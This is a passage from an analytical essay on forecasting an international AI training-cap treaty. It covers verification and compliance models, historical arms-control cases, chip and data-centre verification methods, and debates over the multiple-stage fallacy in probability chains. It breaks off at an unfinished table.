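Suppose the gain from cheating is now equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, while the loss if caught is still 3. The table compares true compliance with recorded compliance, the share of futures in which inspectors find no violation. The last column assumes responses work half the time.

| Chance of detection | True compliance | Recorded compliance | Rules hold |
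|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 91% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 83% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 73% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 85% | 83% |

When the probability of detecting a violation rises from 0.1 to 0.4, true compliance rises but recorded compliance falls, because inspectors find more of the violations. An analyst who saw recorded compliance of about 84 percent could not tell whether three-quarters of the parties were complying or only one in eight.

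The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can appear to comply with a treaty while breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 without any inspections. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

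The illustrative compliance test for an AI treaty covers five years and allows ten more for evidence to surface. For the convention, that window would have closed in March 1990, when the public knew of a disputed outbreak but no official had admitted to a weapons programme. A forecaster who used the convention as a precedent could then have scored it as a success. The evidence that eventually settled the question came from an accident, a defector and a change of government, none of which is likely to produce evidence by a set deadline.

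### The trade-off between transparency and security

Even if better inspection improves compliance and stops some cheats, governments do not demand as much of it as possible. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own government win a war.

Their model has two states. B may build new weapons, and A may respond with a costly measure such as war or an arms build-up of its own. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with a better settlement of their disputes. B keeps the deal only if cheating does not pay:

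δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt. S is the two sides' total benefit from having a deal, and so the most A can offer B as a reward. G is what B would gain from having the new weapons instead of suffering punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitoring exposes it first. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

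The lowest τ that satisfies this inequality is the transparency requirement. It rises when B could arm faster or when the new weapons would matter more. If A's own satellites and spies can meet the requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to open its territory, and more openness may make an attack more attractive to A. The security requirement is the highest level of openness at which A would still prefer to keep the deal. If B's compliance requires a detection probability of at least 0.6, but openness that raises the probability above 0.5 would tempt A to attack, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

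In this model, fear of cheating alone does not prevent arms control. If openness did not weaken B militarily, B could admit enough inspectors to reassure A, however great the temptation to cheat. This result assumes, among other simplifications, that inspections cost little and that the states can agree on how intrusive to make them.

In the model, adoption and detection are linked in two opposite ways. Adding inspectors to a given draft may make states less likely to adopt it, as in the example of strict and lax treaties. But states reach deals mainly where monitoring is adequate, so adoption is also evidence that detection is good. Under this theory, a forecaster should set the probability of detection given adoption higher than its average across all the agreements states might consider. The increase should not be too large, because states signed the Biological Weapons Convention although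 nobody could check compliance with it.

### Three histories of refused inspections

By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute much of this obstruction to fear for the regime's survival. The most disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam personally. The United States was trying to get Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

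Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and that the war would have been avoided. That is hard to establish, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes after sanctions ended, and the United States might have wanted to remove Saddam even with perfect inspections. The case does show that a government's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the inspectors' home governments want to overthrow it.

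Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Land and air forces were harder to check because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscripts could quickly expand an army. Checking them would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

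Countries kept only roughly to the warship limits. The Admiralty expected its spies to notice a large excess but not a small one, and the known violations included cruisers a fifth heavier than announced. If an AI treaty relied on satellites and spies, its members might similarly detect a giant training run but miss one slightly above the cap. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous the extra computation would be.

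During the Cold War, a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the first strategic arms agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the development of satellite surveillance, which let each side count the other's launchers. The missiles had also become easier to recognise. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles once used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s many missiles sat in hardened silos. Either change would have made detection easier without either side having to admit inspectors.

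The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty covered mobile missiles that satellites could lose track of, so it needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. In the second round it proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without exposing the technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its military was using secrecy largely to hide waste and incompetence.

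The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of global military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has probably been a common obstacle. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and they judge how severe the trade-off was partly from the negotiations whose results they want to explain. Soviet leaders also became less worried about inspectors while their relations with the United States were improving. Better relations could have made both the treaty and the inspections acceptable, as a common cause does in the crisis model.

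### Where AI fits among dual-use technologies

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, extends this argument to AI, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Two properties affect how easily states can control such technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might find beside it.

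Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Warships are more widely integrated but easy to recognise from outside. Biotechnology has the worst combination, because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the surrounding plant may hold many legitimate commercial secrets. Spacecraft became similarly difficult in the 1970s, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

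How easily an AI treaty can be verified depends largely on what it limits. A ban on military uses would be very hard to check, because a model that plans deliveries and one that plans air strikes could run on the same chips. A cap on training is more promising because, as Daley points out, a large run needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power and cooling, and relies on a concentrated supply chain. But the same data centre may also serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

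### What verification research offers

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check that the declared uses of large AI data centres follow the rules and that nobody has undeclared uses or hidden data centres. Six largely independent layers of verification could eventually do both.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
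|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain, and analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
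| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Governments will probably be able to circumvent the first three verification layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could provide some assurance much sooner, but they all depend partly on people disclosing what they know. A government that used a small, loyal team could therefore defeat all three at once.

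*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects most of the methods it reviews to need years of research, but proposes that inspectors could often visit data centres instead. Visits would make verification possible sooner, but they would expose more information than a well-designed device would, so the trade-off between transparency and security would be worst at the beginning. Negotiators of a treaty signed in the next few years might therefore have to choose between intrusive inspections that governments dislike and lighter ones that miss too much.

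Some methods could ease that choice. *Mechanisms* describes limits on the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but their link to the outside would be too slow for large-scale training, though fast enough for users to query a finished model. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the code. Like the sensor at the missile plant, this method would let them check for one prohibited activity while learning relatively little about the rest.

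Better technology won't necessarily make agreement easier. Daley argues that AI tools that find prohibited training runs could also extract secrets from inspection data that seems harmless. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal when a company runs its experiments, especially if analysts combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected government would then release less data. The resulting uncertainty would help domestic opponents demand stricter checks, which would revive the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis can raise the chance of detection but also reduce how much openness a state can safely allow.

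Daley proposes designing inspections so that a government can confirm what its rival has collected and kept. Nobody has shown that such a system would work against a determined state. A forecaster should therefore not raise the probabilities of both detection and adoption merely because a new monitoring device works in a laboratory, since the device helps adoption only if the inspected party also believes that it leaks little information.

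### How breakout time changes the value of detection

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the dangerous capability once it started cheating. The 2015 Iran deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a nuclear weapon. Daley similarly argues that if inspectors discover a prohibited AI training run only after the model has been trained and copied, their report comes too late to be a warning.

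In Gan's model, breakout time shrinks as a pause goes on, so inspectors become less useful even if their methods don't change. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project, and other governments need three months to respond.

| Cheating begins | Breakout time | Found before breakout | Found in time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 71.8% | 61.3% |
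| After one year | 8.6 months | 59.6% | 44.6% |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 45.1% | 24.8% |

For a state that gains 1 if its cheating succeeds and loses 3 if it is caught in time, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of timely detection is below 25 percent. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile in the first two rows, but it becomes worthwhile in the third, where the chance falls just below that threshold. A forecaster who measured detection in the first year and applied that rate to the whole treaty would overestimate both detection and compliance.

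To restore the original 61.3 percent after two years, inspectors would need a 30 percent chance of finding the project each month instead of 10 percent, which would probably require more intrusive access. Negotiators could instead lengthen the breakout time by limiting each country's stock of chips or by capping AI further below the dangerous level. They could also prepare the response in advance, since cutting the delay from three months to one would raise timely detection in the last row from 24.8 to 39.1 percent without extra inspections.

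### Whether stricter terms cost members

A lower cap makes a treaty deeper, and deeper treaties may attract fewer states. In environmental agreements, the reported correlation between depth and enforcement is 0.74, which fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper commitments need stronger punishments. But the correlation covers only finished treaties, so it does not measure how many states stayed out or how many demanding drafts never became treaties.

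Membership data give a more direct test. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They adjusted for how long each agreement had been open and the type of problem it addressed.

| Provision | Estimated change in ratifications |
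|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Numerical targets, which would include a cap on training, reduced membership. Monitoring and enforcement apparently did not, which seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman. But the estimates for both are imprecise, so either could still cause a moderate loss of members. The standard error for monitoring implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 22 percent fewer ratifications to 43 percent more, and the interval for enforcement is almost the same.

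Bernauer and colleagues also warn that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may have little effect in practice. The study records only whether a treaty has such a provision, so a duty to file reports might count the same as letting foreign inspectors into a weapons factory. It also covers only treaties that negotiators agreed on, and they may already have removed the terms that would have deterred states from joining. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore probably understates how much specific targets deter states, and may also understate the deterrent effect of monitoring and enforcement.

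Counting countries can also mislead. By 2006 the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, had 109 ratifications in these data, but the United States had not ratified it. The statistical model had predicted only 64 ratifications. An AI treaty could likewise gain a hundred members and still fail the adoption test because one of the two essential powers stayed out. For such a treaty, the record of refused arms inspections is more relevant than the environmental average, although it covers far fewer cases.

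Stricter inspection may be worthwhile even if fewer states join as a result. In the earlier table of true and recorded compliance, raising detection from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the chance that the rules hold from 0.47 to 0.83. The chance of adoption could then fall by 43 percent before the treaty's overall chance of success dropped below its original level. Above a detection probability of two-thirds, however, every state in that example already complies, so more intrusive inspection would reduce the chance of adoption without improving compliance.

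### What enforcement adds

A treaty that is easy to ratify is of little use if its provisions do not change behaviour. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. For environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties, enforcement measures, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, were the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association.

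This pattern would follow from the rules-hold formula if many treaties had inspectors but no effective response. When r is close to zero, raising d has almost no effect unless exposure itself deters the state. But the meta-analysis did not test that explanation, and some oversight provisions may have been too weak to detect much.

The review is also a limited guide to AI because it includes only treaties with more than two countries, which leaves out the American and Soviet agreements that most resemble an AI treaty between two powers. States also choose which treaties to enforce. If they accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, enforcement will be associated with good results even if it causes none of them. One of the researchers told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because members can punish a violation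 by withdrawing trade benefits even when the treaty does not require it.

The measured effects were also larger when studies dated a treaty from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change governments' behaviour. Screening could produce the same result, as when IMF members lifted their payment restrictions shortly before accepting Article VIII. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better, perhaps because small groups write stronger rules or because their members agreed from the start.

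The study gives forecasters a reason to estimate r separately and to be sceptical of a treaty that responds to cheating only by publicising it. It does not give a value for r. For AI, the most relevant evidence would be which penalties the treaty text prescribes, who can impose them, and whether a government could carry them out against the United States or China within the breakout time.

### Terms that both Beijing and Washington would accept

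The largest effect Bernauer and colleagues found came from assistance to developing countries, which suggests that negotiators can offset demanding terms with benefits. This is harder between rivals. Friedman objects that Plan A makes the agreement attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the technological frontier. These are the concessions most likely to make the United States refuse. China, in turn, would see a treaty that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Because the two countries disagree about who should gain, more inspection cannot solve the problem.

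The best reply is that each government should compare the treaty with a race, which may be bad for both. Suppose the United States and China both believe that racing has a 40 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves neither with anything, and that otherwise the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning the whole prize and China has a 30 percent chance. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the prize to the United States and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to China. If a treaty cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, the United States is better off with any share above 47 percent, and China with any share above 20 percent. Both therefore do better than by racing if the United States gets between 47 and 80 percent and China gets the rest.

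This reply depends on what the governments believe. If both thought that racing was no more dangerous than the treaty, they would gain nothing by avoiding a race, and each concession to Beijing would be a loss to Washington. Optimism about winning also narrows the range of deals that both would accept. If Washington thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning and Beijing thought its own chance was 50 percent, Washington would demand at least 60 percent of the prize and Beijing at least 33 percent, which leaves almost no room for a bargain.

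The division would also have to last. If China used its access to catch up, it might later demand a larger share, and American negotiators would anticipate this before signing. Some prizes may be impossible to divide. Daley notes that if a large enough lead gave a country a lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to accept even limited monitoring. The reply therefore shows that Friedman's objection can be overcome, but only where both governments strongly fear a catastrophe and neither is confident of winning.

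Forecasters can overestimate the chance of adoption if they consider each government separately. Suppose Beijing would accept a generous text with probability 0.6 and a strict one with probability 0.1, while Washington would accept the generous text with probability 0.1 and the strict one with probability 0.6. A forecaster who assumed each government would get the text it prefers would multiply 0.6 by 0.6 and get 0.36. But both governments have to sign the same text. If their decisions are independent once the text is fixed, the chance that both accept it is 0.06, whichever version it is.

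## The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

Multiplying the probabilities in a treaty forecast is easy, but it is hard to choose the steps and estimate how likely each one is, given the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2016 that people do this so badly that they should not use the method at all. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a middling probability and trusts the small product. If he is right, step-by-step forecasts would make almost any treaty look hopeless.

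### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage. Multiplied together, these gave Trump at best about a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

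Yudkowsky wrote the critique in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent. This gap is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's nomination, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. It is still an imperfect test, because traders in March knew how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals had dropped out. Silver, forecasting the previous August, would have had to average over narrow wins and landslides.

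Silver did update his estimate. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that in early January, when Trump had arguably passed two stages, Silver gave him a 12 or 13 percent chance, while the original figures implied about 6 percent. In his own post-mortem, Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model. His team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data. The election analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model but thought the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. On that view, Silver's main mistake was neglecting the evidence, and a single overall guess could have been just as wrong.

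Wang also discusses a suggestion from the post-mortem that the starting estimate should have been 10 to 12 percent. Raising the probability of each of the six stages from 0.50 to 0.70 increases the final forecast more than sevenfold, to about 12 percent.

### The alleged errors on a treaty chain

Yudkowsky's critique combines several charges, and a forecast can be guilty of one and innocent of the rest.

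Using marginal probabilities in place of conditional ones can make the forecast too low or too high. In the crisis-and-calm model, it gave 0.025 when the true chance was 0.053. In the example of strict and lax treaties, it gave 0.079 when the true chance was 0.042.

Yudkowsky suspects that people who try to condition on earlier stages still update too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one. In the crisis-and-calm model, the correct probabilities after adoption are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.58, while the marginal probabilities are each 0.50. A forecaster who moved only halfway from the marginal to the correct values would use about 0.575, 0.60 and 0.54, and would estimate the treaty's chance of success at 0.037.

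A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, to illustrate the difficulty. The programmer Jeff Kaufman had published a chain of estimates implying about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one reason might be that cryonics had become a large, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. Similarly, a treaty forecaster should ask what could have led the United States and China to accept a cap on training before estimating whether they would comply.

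**Ignoring alternative routes.** Arbital points out that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the endgame was not a separate obstacle. In the treaty chain, detecting cheating may be unnecessary if every party complies. Allowing for full compliance and for successful responses to cheating raised the running example's estimate from 0.025 to 0.0625.

Choosing middling probabilities for every step can make the overall estimate too low. The market price of 74 percent required a chance of about 0.9 at one of Trump's two remaining stages and 0.8 at the other, so someone who considers 0.9 overconfident could never reach that price. Suppose a treaty forecaster divides adoption into eight steps, such as opening talks, agreeing on a text and signing it. A probability of 0.8 at each step gives a 0.17 chance of adoption. If the correct figure is 0.95, because most of the difficulty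 is over once serious talks begin, the chance is 0.66.

**Adding stages to reach a low answer.** Splitting a stage into smaller ones does no harm if the estimator raises the probabilities to match. A 0.50 chance of compliance over five years is the same as a chance of about 0.87 in each year, given compliance so far. But a sceptic who asks about each year separately and accepts 0.70 as a reasonable answer each time will get 0.17 for the five years. Whatever the sceptic's motive, the mistake is letting the answer fall merely because the list gets longer, and a hopeful person could make it too.

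### The Carlsmith reviewers

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum, argued that critics worry too much about alternative routes and too little about correlation. The contributor used reviews of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplies conditional probabilities along a chain: advanced AI becomes feasible, developers have strong incentives to build it, alignment proves hard, deployed systems seek power, and they succeed in taking it. The reviewers gave their own probabilities for these stages.

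The contributor converted these probabilities to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculated the correlation between each pair of stages across reviewers. More of the correlations were positive than chance would explain if the correlations were independent of one another. Shared habits of thought could produce this pattern. For example, someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly may think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned system could take over.

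This is weak evidence, as the contributor acknowledges. Each stage appears in several pairs, so the correlations are not independent, which invalidates the significance test. The contributor also left out one reviewer and mapped another's different stages onto Carlsmith's. Most importantly, the correlations measure disagreement between reviewers. If some reviewers are pessimistic about every stage and others optimistic, their answers will correlate even if every reviewer has conditioned correctly.

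Such disagreement does matter when someone combines the answers of a panel. Suppose one expert gives each of four links a conditional probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.3, and we trust them equally. Averaging their numbers at each link gives 0.6, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.13. Multiplying each expert's own numbers first gives 0.656 and 0.008, which average 0.33. The first result is too low because it doesn't account for the fact that if the hopeful expert is right about adoption, the same expert is probably right about the later links too.

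The LessWrong contributor makes a similar point about a single forecaster. People usually analyse a claim in stages because someone else believes it. If the early stages succeed when the forecaster expected them to fail, the forecaster should put more trust in the other person's worldview, including on the later stages. A trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated.

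Adoption of a treaty, though, supports every theory that predicted it. Optimists expect governments to sign because they fear AI, while some cynics expect them to sign and then cheat. The contributor also gives a mathematical result that an idealised reasoner comes to trust a simple process once that process has produced enough true statements. But the result describes what happens in the limit, so it gives little guidance on how much to update after one of four steps succeeds.

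### Replies to the critique

The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so anyone who objects to a multiple-stage estimate has to show that some of its probabilities are wrong or that the outcome doesn't require every stage. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss any multiple-stage argument without finding such a mistake.

Some critics also use the method they condemn. One gave a skilled forecaster a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80 percent for the second, and so on down to 50 percent for the sixth. Multiplying these gives an 8 percent chance of underestimating none of the six. But the six figures are themselves rough guesses, and the calculation ignores that an overestimate at one stage could offset an underestimate at another.

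Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that a footnote had explained that every probability was conditional on the earlier steps going well. Kaufman had considered other routes, such as physically reviving the body, but gave that one less than a 0.1 percent chance. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work and had set a threshold for signing up before doing the calculation. But Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to fully imagine the earlier steps succeeding, and that the first version of the estimate had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone implied a 75 percent chance of failure.

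Kaufman also asked how often the method goes wrong, since Yudkowsky had offered only two examples. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will pass each step towards a purchase and multiply those shares. Kaufman says this works much better than a single guess. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used stages all the time. Neither example transfers easily to treaties. Companies can measure how many customers reach each step, and tournament forecasters quickly learn whether they were right, but no one has observed an AI treaty at any of the four links.

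Silver's failure is also a single case that critics chose because it failed. If someone correctly gives each of 50 independent events a 2 percent chance, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one of them happens. Trump's nomination favours a forecast of 12 percent over one of 2 percent by six to one. But Silver had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, earlier candidates whose support collapsed, and a fair test of the method would include candidates like them. Arbital accepts that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable, but criticises the numbers for the last stages.

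The reverse error is to make an outcome look likely by listing many ways it could happen. An advocate can always think of another route, just as a sceptic can think of another obstacle. Suppose an advocate describes five routes to an AI treaty, such as a crisis, a change of president or pressure from allies, and gives each a 20 percent chance. Adding the chances gives 100 percent, which suggests the treaty is certain. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same thaw in relations between the United States and China, it is 20 percent.

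### Experiments on compound events

People who judge the probability of a chain of events without calculating tend to overestimate it. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), subjects chose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. They overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Their judgements stayed too close to the probability of the individual events. If a treaty had ten steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, a forecaster making this error would estimate its chance at near 0.9, although the true chance would be 0.35.

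In the conjunction fallacy, people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda, whose interests suggested she was a feminist. In one version reported in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), 85 percent of 142 participants thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

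Professionals make similar errors when forecasting diplomacy. In July 1982, two groups at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their typical answer was 0.14 percent. The other estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their typical answer was 0.47 percent. Adding the invasion made the story more convincing, even though both events together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Readers of a detailed scenario such as *AI 2040* could overestimate the chance of an AI agreement for the same reason.

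In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny tested whether experience helps people estimate the chance that two events both happen. They had 29 students watch repeated draws of marbles from five boxes and then estimate the chance of particular pairs of draws. The students overestimated these chances by 0.18 on average after the first round and by 0.17 after twice as much practice. Most of them seemed to be averaging the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If a treaty has a 0.20 chance of adoption and a 0.80 chance of compliance once adopted, someone who averaged these with a weight of 0.8 on the lower figure would get 0.32, twice the correct product of 0.16. In a second experiment, memory aids that displayed the individual probabilities reduced the bias.

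These experiments support writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities. They do not refute Yudkowsky, whose complaint is about people who multiply but choose poor probabilities.

In the unpacking effect, an event seems more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Kaufman gives the example of a person who puts the chance of war at 50 percent, then also gives 50 percent each to war with Russia and war with China. This effect can make a treaty forecast too low if the forecaster spells out ways the treaty could fail, or too high if the forecaster spells out ways it could succeed.

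Random error can also pull estimates towards the middle. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes several biases to noise in people's recall of past cases. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance of misremembering each success as a failure, and the same chance of misremembering each failure as a success. An event with probability p will then seem to have probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The table applies this formula to four links with equal conditional probabilities.

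| True chance of each link | True chance of all four | Multiplying noisy estimates of the links | Noisy estimate of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps does worse than guessing the treaty's chance directly when every step is likely to succeed, which is the situation Yudkowsky worries about. It does better when the treaty is unlikely to succeed, because direct guesses at small probabilities tend to be too high. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, since the less consistent students in the marble experiment made no more conjunction errors than the others. People also tend to answer 0.5 when they feel they know little about an event, and few people know much about how an AI treaty's inspections would work.

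### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating their parts and multiplying. The table shows the typical factor by which each group missed the true value, where 1 is a perfect estimate.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Product of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year in the US | 93 | 1.9 |
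| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question into parts improved estimates for five of the six very large quantities in the experiment and worsened them for three of the four small ones. It failed badly for the number of Argentine immigrants because people found the parts as hard to estimate as the total, and their errors on the parts did not cancel out. Compliance may be easier to judge than a treaty's overall success because other treaties provide some evidence, but the effectiveness of a training cap may be no easier.

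MacGregor and Armstrong also warn about errors in the same direction, like those of a habitually pessimistic forecaster. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* gives the same warning about multiplying estimates.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) is more relevant to a treaty's chance of success than studies of quantities like car accidents, because it studied probabilities. It found that combining conditional judgements was more accurate and reliable than judging directly, and it attributes the gain to smaller random errors and less extreme answers. A forecaster who estimates the chance of compliance separately in a crisis and in calm times, then averages the two, might gain in the same way. Multiplying many probabilities is different, because it can make the answer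 more extreme. Few studies have directly compared multiplied probabilities with single forecasts of the same yes-or-no event.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a related technique for questions about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about which events would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview-based questions were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms.

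"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected the answer to change their estimates, so the study does not show that conditional questions make forecasts more accurate. But it could eventually test Yudkowsky's claim about imagined success. As the questions resolve, researchers can compare how much the forecasters change their estimates with how much they expected to.

Automated systems could provide a larger test of accuracy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 varied questions and resolved them several months later. Researchers could randomly assign such questions to direct or step-by-step forecasting and compare the scores. That would answer Kaufman's question about how often the step-by-step method goes wrong, at least for forecasts a few months ahead.

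The dependence problem remains when forecasting is automated. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) starts from a prior probability and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, assuming that the pieces are independent once the outcome is known. If the prior chance of a treaty is 0.20 and each of three news reports doubles the odds, the system would raise the chance to 0.67. But if all three reports came from the same leak, the chance should rise only to 0.33, so ignoring dependence in this case makes the treaty look too likely.

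### Four conditions for a pause

A 2026 essay on LessWrong argues that a global pause in AI development is almost certainly impossible. Its author names four conditions that a pause would need and, rather than multiplying probabilities, argues that each one fails.

| Condition | Why the author thinks it fails |
|---|---|
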